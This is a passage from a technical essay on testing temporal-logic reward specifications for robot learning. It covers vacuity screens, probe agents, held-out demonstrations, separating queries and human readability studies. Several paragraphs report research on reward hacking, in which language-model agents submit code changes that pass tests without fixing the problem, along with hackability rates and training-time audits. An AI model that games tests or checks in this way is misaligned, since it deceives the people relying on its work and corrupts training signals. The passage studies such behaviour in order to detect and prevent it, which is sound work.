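Bacchiani then examined 173 published specifications (149 formulas and 24 reward machine tasks) without training any agents. They contained 4,526 places where a designer could replace part of a formula. For 3,482 of these, the altered formula matched one produced by changing a different place, so an experiment couldn't attribute an effect to either part. Another check flagged 1,297 places as necessary to the whole formula, like the goal in "eventually reach the goal". Some places had both problems, and only 631 (14%) passed the screen for such problems. A formula can fail the screen at every place and still be a good reward, because the screen only checks whether its parts suit the experiment.

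### Training a probe agent

The most demanding test is to train an agent on the formula in simulation and have someone judge the runs that satisfy it. Liu and colleagues' adversarial retraining is similar, but it labels every run of the policy as wrong, whereas a judge can accept runs that differ from the demonstrations but are still correct.

A probe should have a reason to take shortcuts. Under C without discounting, a probe might dry off by chance. The designer should therefore give a discounted reward at the first charge, which favours the shorter wet route. The designer should also move the puddles and chargers and use starting positions that no demonstration covered, since some shortcuts exist only there.

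The number of runs to judge depends on how rare the fault is. If 10% of successful runs are wrong, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong run. If only 1% are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 299. Runs from one trained policy may all look alike, so it is better to judge runs from several probes.

The best measurements of this kind of test come from software. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined programming tasks that reward an agent when its change to a program passes a set of tests. Rajan used a language model to look for changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem, then ran each passing change and the reference fix, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

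The number of tasks found hackable depended heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 found 22.4% of 49 tasks hackable, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three attempts. Those attempts found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, for a total of 35 different tasks. An attacker that finds no shortcut may therefore just be too weak, and repeated attempts can find shortcuts that a single attempt misses.

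Judging the runs was also difficult. When the attacker didn't see the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the correct fix. A language model judged whether new tests blocked the exploits, and it was wrong in 38% of the cases that Rajan could check by running the code, even after a filter had removed tests that rejected the reference fix. A gridworld designer has no reference program to run, so the teacher, or someone else who knows the task, has to look at the robot's runs.

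Closing a loophole can also rule out correct behavior. Of the tests that a language model wrote to block the exploits, 61.9% also rejected the reference fix. A designer who adds a clause after watching a probe should at least check that all the demonstrations still satisfy the formula.

Even a careful search before training can miss shortcuts. *MiMo-V2.6*, a 2026 report on a language model, describes several rounds in which "hack agents" attacked the training environments and engineers repaired them. The engineers still audited runs throughout training, because an improving policy may find shortcuts that the earlier attackers missed, and they gave zero reward to confirmed cases. Confirmed hacking stayed below 2% of runs. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a project to train groups of language-model agents. That project also began with audits, but its engineers still merged 305 fixes across 114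 environment repositories during the run.

Designers should publish the judges' findings. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, notes that benchmarks report a policy's pass rate on the success check far more often than the check's error rate. If a robot satisfies its formula in every episode but a judge rejects 5 of 40 runs, the better estimate of its success rate is 87.5%.

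### Requirements the formula never contained

Formula C shows why the tests that take less compute aren't enough. It is satisfiable, has no redundant clauses and isn't trivially true. Its random satisfaction rate is unremarkable, and an agent that stands still gets no reward. Strengthening either clause makes the formula *false*, so every part of C matters in every successful run and its vacuity scores are 0. T, the correct formula, can score 0.7 on *dry*. The weak formula C therefore looks better than T by this measure, because the tests can only change or remove existing clauses.

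Ball and Kupferman treat this as a separate question, completeness, and say that it isn't clear how to check it. They point out that behaviour missing from a specification has probably escaped the designer's attention too. One partial approach from verification is to alter the system instead of the formula. If the specification still holds, it doesn't cover the part that changed. For demonstrations, a program could take a run that crosses water, cut out the visit to the drying tile, and check whether the formula still accepts it. C accepts the altered run. But a good formula also accepts an altered run when the change is harmless, such as one extra step over a blank tile, and only someone who knows the task can tell the two cases apart.

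In some settings, outside data can be used to check automatically whether a specification is too weak. *SpecRL* trains language models to write specifications for existing programs, and it runs each program to find the right output. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] must give 5. A test can pair that input with a wrong output, such as 100. A specification that only requires the output to be at least as large as every element would accept 100. Half of the maximum reward depends on the share of such wrong outputs that a specification rejects.

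Trivially true specifications get zero reward. They would otherwise earn 0.5, while a serious attempt that fails verification earns at most 0.2. This rule targets obvious cases, such as a guarantee that reads *true*, so wrong answers are needed to expose subtler weakness. When the researchers removed the reward for rejecting wrong answers, the share of wrong answers that the specifications rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. When they instead removed the reward for passing verification, the share rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning began. This method doesn't carry over directly to robots, because a robot's designer has no program that defines the right behaviour.

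A written instruction is another source of outside information. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses one language-model agent to turn a programming task's description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another to formalize the tests. A proof checker then determines whether any program could satisfy both. On tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the system detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts. This method would not expose C, because C doesn't contradict the instruction "dry off before charging". A robot that dries off before charging satisfies both.

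To find weakness, the designer must check whether the formula implies the instruction. A solver can do this by searching for a feasible trace that satisfies C but breaks the drying rule. It would find the trace in which the robot walks through the puddle straight onto the charger. The search takes little effort once someone has written the rule down.

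## Testing for excessive specificity before deployment

A single written rule can show that a formula is too weak, because any run that satisfies the formula and breaks the rule is a mistake. Finding a run that obeys the rule but fails the formula doesn't show that the formula is too specific, because the run may be unacceptable for another reason. For example, if a robot dries off and then drives into lava, it obeys the drying rule, but D correctly rejects the run. To show that a formula is too specific, a designer needs a run that the formula rejects and the teacher would accept.

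### Held-out demonstrations

The teacher's demonstrations are the easiest source of acceptable runs. The designer sets some aside, infers a formula from the rest, and checks whether the formula accepts the ones set aside.

Suppose a formula wrongly rejects a fraction r of the teacher's runs. The probability that it accepts all of ten independent runs is (1 − r)¹⁰, which falls to 5% at r = 0.26. So if a formula accepts all ten held-out demonstrations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fraction it wrongly rejects is still about 26%. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 demonstrations without a rejection.

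With only five demonstrations, the designer can hold out each one in turn, infer a formula from the other four, and test it on the one held out. A learner that lists traces, as in E, fails this test badly because its formula rejects the held-out trace unless it matches one of the four listed. A learner that adds F nw, as in D, still passes every time because all five demonstrations end at the north-west charger.

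If one run in 20 ends in the south-east, ten held-out runs have only a 40% chance of including one. If no teacher ever goes there, D passes with any number of held-out runs. Holding out all the runs of one teacher can reveal a personal habit, but not one that every teacher shares. The teachers may all charge in the north-west because every run starts near that corner. In that case the designer should ask for a few demonstrations from other starting positions, or with the north-west charger occupied.

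### The best that any policy could do

A designer can also compute the highest probability with which any policy could satisfy the formula. This needs a model of the environment but no training. Let V_k(s, q) be that probability when the robot is on tile s, the formula's automaton is in state q, and k steps remain. With no steps left, V₀(s, q) is 1 if q is accepting and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

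V_k(s, q) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′, δ(q, L(s′))),

where the sum runs over the possible next tiles s′. For a 10 × 10 grid, an automaton with ten states and 40-step episodes, a program has to take this maximum 40,000 times, which is a trivial amount of work.

The designer should run the computation from every starting position and on every map where the robot may have to work. On the ordinary grid, D scores 1 from any start that leaves enough time to reach the north-west. It scores 0 from a start beside the south-east charger if the episode is too short to cross the map. It also scores 0 from every start on a map without the north-west charger, and 0.6 on the slippery map. E scores 1 from the demonstrated starting position and 0 from a position too far away for the robot to reach a charger at any recorded time.

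A low score can come from the map rather than the formula. If every route to every charger were slippery, T would also score 0.6. The designer can look for the cause by dropping one clause at a time. On the slippery map, dropping F nw from D raises the score from 0.6 to 1. But dropping G ¬lava may do the same, if the robot can slide into lava and drive on to the charger. This shows which clauses make the task harder, but the designer still has to decide which ones the task needs.

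In a large environment, the designer may have to train an agent instead, but its success rate is only a lower bound on the best achievable probability.

### Changing a demonstration in ways that shouldn't matter

The check for missing clauses cut the drying tile out of a good run to make a bad one. To test for excessive specificity, a program instead changes a good run in a way that should leave it acceptable, then checks whether the formula still accepts it. Three kinds of change cover most of the ways in which a formula can memorize its demonstrations:

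- Timing: the robot pauses for a step, so everything after that happens one step later.
- Equivalent objects: the robot uses the south-east charger instead of the north-west one, or a blue cup instead of a red one.
- Order: the robot places the spoon before the fork.

D accepts the delayed run but rejects the run to the other charger. E rejects both, unless the changed run happens to match another demonstration. Together with the earlier tests, this gives:

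| Test | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Ten held-out demonstrations, all ending in the north-west | accepts all | rejects nearly all |
| Best achievable probability from the usual start | 1 | 1 |
| The same from beside the south-east charger, with too little time to cross the map | 0 | 0 |
| A demonstration delayed by one step | accepts | rejects |
| A proper run to the south-east charger only | rejects | rejects |

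A learner can be designed to avoid some timing errors. Shehab and colleagues offer an optional constraint for tasks in which durations don't matter: if reading a label moves the reward machine to a new state, reading the same label again must leave it there. Pauses already have no effect on T, because repeating a step several times in a row doesn't change whether a formula without the X operator is true.

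The designer has to check that a changed run is feasible, for instance by replaying it in a simulator, and has to know which changes are harmless. Someone who thinks of swapping the chargers has already partly noticed the problem with F nw. A program can do some of this work by trying every swap of neighbouring steps and every replacement of one object by another of the same type. For a table with eight objects, each demonstration gives seven swaps of neighbouring placements. A person then needs to review only the changed runs that the formula rejects, to separate correct rejections, such as the bowl before the small plate, from incorrect ones, such as the spoon before the fork.

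### Runs on which two formulas disagree

As in the interactive training described earlier, a person's judgement is more useful if a program chooses the runs carefully. Suppose the learner proposes D, but T also fits all the demonstrations. The program searches for a run that one formula accepts and the other rejects, and asks the person whether the run is acceptable. If the person accepts a run that D rejects, D is too specific. If the person rejects a run that D accepts, D is too weak. If the person agrees with D, the answer rules out T.

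The program can find such a run with progression, the step-by-step rewriting described at the start. It rewrites T and D side by side and stops when one remainder would accept the run so far and the other would reject it. On blank tiles neither formula changes, and both would reject. When the robot reaches the south-east charger, F charge disappears from both formulas. What remains of T would now accept, but D still contains F nw and would reject. If the program considers all conceivable traces, the shortest one that separates T from D is the single step {charge}. If it follows only moves that the map allows, it might return

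∅, ∅, ∅, {charge},

in which the robot crosses three blank tiles and charges in the south-east. The person doesn't need to see either formula. Accepting this run eliminates D, while rejecting it would eliminate T and show that the north-west charger was a real requirement.

Three questions are enough to separate T from the other five candidates. Accepting a proper run to the south-east charger eliminates D and E. Rejecting a run through water straight onto a charger eliminates A and C. Rejecting a run that only moves back and forth over blank tiles eliminates B.

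Asking a person can also settle cases that the demonstrations leave open, such as whether the drying rule should use W or U. The program can show a robot that charges properly and then ends the episode in a puddle, and the person can immediately say whether that is acceptable.

### Searching all the formulas that fit

Roy and Huang turned this idea into a complete learning method. The learner starts with ten traces, some labelled acceptable and others unacceptable. It lists every LTLf formula up to a given size that agrees with all the labels, and takes the smallest as its hypothesis. It then compares the hypothesis with the rival formulas on the list, one at a time. If no trace separates the two, they are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking the teacher. Otherwise, the teacher labels a trace that separates them, and the learner removes every formula that disagrees with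 the label. If this removes the hypothesis, the rival replaces it.

The learner is guaranteed to end with a formula equivalent to the target if the target is on the list, the teacher's labels are correct, and the learner always finds a separating trace when one exists. Every answer removes the hypothesis or the rival, along with all formulas equivalent to it, and no answer can remove the target. The learner stops only when no trace separates the remaining formulas, so they must all be equivalent to the target. If the list contains N formulas that differ in meaning, the learner needs at most N − 1 questions after the initial sample. The same argument works within an environment if the learner considers only feasible traces.

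Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. Twenty were over arbitrary traces with three propositions, and 16 were in four small environments: an office, a taxi grid, and two rooms with a key and a locked door. They ran each target five times with different random seeds. When the learner compared the hypothesis with all its rivals, it identified the target in all 180 runs. After the initial sample, it needed an average of 6.2 further questions for arbitrary traces and 2.5 within the environments, even though it generated up to 5.1 million formulas in a run. In the environments, it also dropped about 310 equivalent rivals per run without asking the teacher about them.

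Stopping early was much less reliable. When the learner compared the hypothesis with only three rivals per round, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of the 100 runs on arbitrary traces and in 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in environments, depending on how it ordered the rivals. Putting the most similar rivals first worked worst on arbitrary traces, because these rivals were often the hypothesis written in another way. The learner then found nothing to ask about and stopped, although other rivals would have shown the mistake.

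### What random test runs can guarantee

Roy and Huang also give a check on the final formula that works even if the target was never on the list. The teacher labels P new random runs. If the formula agrees with every label, with confidence 1 − δ it disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of such runs. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. At 95% confidence, the limit is 5% with 60 runs and 30% with ten, slightly looser than the exact 26% given above for held-out demonstrations.

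This guarantee can be of little use when a formula is too specific. Under the earlier assumption, random behaviour satisfies T only 5% of the time, so the formula *false*, which rejects every run, disagrees with T on only 5% of random runs. A 5% limit on disagreement therefore hardly distinguishes a good formula from one that no run can satisfy.

The experiments showed the same weakness in random testing. On arbitrary traces, 60 random tests exposed all 44 of the wrong formulas that the learner had returned after stopping early. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed only 21. Roy and Huang estimated that the undetected formulas disagreed with their targets on at most 0.2% of random runs. But an agent trained on such a formula doesn't act randomly, and in every episode it might produce a run on which the formula and its target disagree. Some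 test runs should therefore come from trained agents. Others should come from teachers or planners that do the task in unusual ways, because an agent trained on D isn't rewarded for the runs that D wrongly rejects.

### Hints, and the limits of the guarantee

A teacher who rejects a run often knows why. In Roy and Huang's method, the learner queries the teacher for the kind of requirement involved, such as a missing event or a wrong order, and then for the requirement itself. In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. The hint "every pickup must be followed by a delivery" reduced the number of labelled traces from 20 to 16. Across the benchmarks, when the hint was correct, searching first among formulas of the kind it named reduced the total number of labelled traces by 10% for arbitrary traces and 16% in environments.

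Wrong hints were harmless when the learner used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. When it used them to restrict the search, success fell from 100% to between 54% and 74%. A teacher may cause this problem by describing a habit as a requirement. Suppose the teacher says that the robot should go to the north-west charger, and the learner keeps only formulas that imply F nw. Because all of these formulas reject a run that charges only in the south-east, the learner never asks about that run and so never gets the answer that would correct the mistake.

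The results have three limits. The teacher was a program that knew the target, so the measurements don't include human effort or confusion. Its labels were always correct, though a single wrong label can permanently remove the target. The target was also always on the list, because Roy and Huang set the maximum size to one more than the target's size.

The limit on size is serious in practice. The largest target had seven nodes, counting each operator and each proposition as one. T, as written above, has 15 once W is expanded into the learner's operators. Each additional node multiplied the number of formulas by roughly seven to ten. With a maximum size of nine, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory, so listing every formula up to the size of T is infeasible. A designer can still use separating traces on a short list of candidates from another inference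 method, but there is no guarantee that the list contains the target.

A test must limit the formulas it considers, because no finite set of labelled traces can rule out every formula that is too specific. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* compares "eventually p" with "p by a certain deadline". A trace in which p comes after the deadline separates the two, but for any finite set of accepted traces, some deadline is late enough to fit them all. This problem doesn't arise in a gridworld with 40-step episodes, because a formula with a deadline after the last step accepts the same traces as "eventually p".

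### Can people find the error by reading the formula?

Most of these tests would be unnecessary if a person could read D and notice that F nw doesn't belong there. Researchers often present readability as a main advantage of learned formulas. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) collected 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal logic, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

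They then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a starting position and an STL specification for one team's moves. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, no plan could satisfy it, or some satisfying plans would lose. The last two answers correspond to a formula that is impossible and one that is too weak.

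Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

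Participants preferred an indented English version to the raw formula and to a decision tree, but their accuracy did not differ significantly among the three formats. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Each of 55 adults judged ten specification-map pairs in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, "the robot always wins" or "it can lose". One group only gave answers. The other two also had to draw runs that satisfied the specification, either three winning runs if they answered "always wins" or one losing run if they answered "can lose". One of these two groups got feedback on whether each run satisfied the specification.

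Average accuracy was 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Participants who only answered scored 62%, those who drew runs without feedback 66%, and those who drew runs with feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, although drawing runs roughly doubled the time participants took. Without feedback, 34% of the runs they drew violated the specification. Drawing correct runs could also mislead participants. When a specification allowed a loss, those who wrongly called it valid tended to have drawn three winning runs that satisfied it, which doesn't show that every run satisfying it wins.

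The 45% and the 65% aren't directly comparable, because the studies offered different numbers of answers. Neither study measured how well people notice that an achievable formula is too specific. A specification that allowed only one of several winning routes would count as valid in both, and so would D in the gridworld. I expect this error to be at least as hard to notice, because the reader has to think of a good run that the formula excludes, and nothing in the formula points to it. However, a superfluous clause such as F nw does appear in the formula, unlike a missing drying rule.

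These results also weaken the earlier argument for formulas, that a designer could read the wheeled robot's formula and notice the missing obstacle. Hurley and colleagues list Liu and colleagues, who did the wheeled robot work, and Chou and colleagues, who studied suboptimal demonstrations, among researchers who claim interpretability without testing it on people. Checking a formula for one particular requirement is easier than the participants' task, but it only helps with requirements that the designer thinks to check.

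Part of the difficulty is that people misread the operators. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) catalogued misreadings among students and researchers who knew LTL. A common mistake is assuming that "x until y" requires x to become false when y becomes true. Someone who reads ¬charge U dry this way would think the robot must charge the moment it reaches the drying tile, and might reject a correct formula as too specific.

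Writing the formula by hand isn't a good way to avoid the problem. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants demonstrated an arrangement of objects with 12 intended conditions and also wrote a specification for it. On average, the specifications inferred from demonstrations contained 92% of the conditions, while the written ones contained 28%. The study used a language for spatial arrangements instead of temporal logic, and these figures don't count superfluous conditions.

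People do better with narrower tasks. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that participants without training in logic could use an interface to describe an agent's behaviour as LTLf queries and understand the results, without having to work out everything that a formula allows.

### Judging runs instead of formulas

Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people edge cases, such as runs that satisfy an STL formula with very low robustness, which can expose a formula that is too weak. To expose one that is too specific, a program should also show runs that narrowly violate it. One example is the wheeled robot run described earlier, which reaches region A one step too late.

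Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested a tool called PICK that shows people examples on which candidate formulas disagree. In two studies using regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and access-control policies, they compared PICK with reading the candidates directly, with 50 people in each group. On one text pattern, 22% of the people who read the candidates chose the right one, against 60% and 72% in the two groups that judged examples. On another, where no candidate was right, 26% of the readers noticed, while 66% and 70% of the people in the other two groups ended up rejecting every candidate. On other problems the gain was smaller, and often not statistically significant.

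In the LTL study in *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), fifty people with essentially no knowledge of LTL judged traces of coloured lights for three tasks, such as "red is on in exactly one state". The candidates were formulas, including mistaken ones, that LTL-trained people had written for the same tasks in earlier studies. The novices judged a median of 13 traces when there were nine candidates, ten when there were seven, and eight when there were three. They arrived at the correct formula 56% of the time, while the trained people had written a correct one 43% to 44% of the time. Most of the advantage came from one task, and choosing a formula from a list is a different job from writing one. The study also had no group that read the formulas.

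The novices still ended up without the correct formula 44% of the time, so a method that relies on human labels has to tolerate mistakes. If a person labels each run correctly with probability 0.95, independently, all 16 labels are correct only 44% of the time. Under Roy and Huang's rule, any one mistake eliminates the correct formula. PICK normally eliminates a candidate only after two contrary answers. Prasad and colleagues adopted this rule because many participants in early trials had eliminated every candidate when a single mistake was enough to eliminate one. With 16 labels, requiring two contrary answers would raise the probability that the correct formula survives from 44% to 81%. The wrong candidates also survive longer, so the person has more runs to judge.
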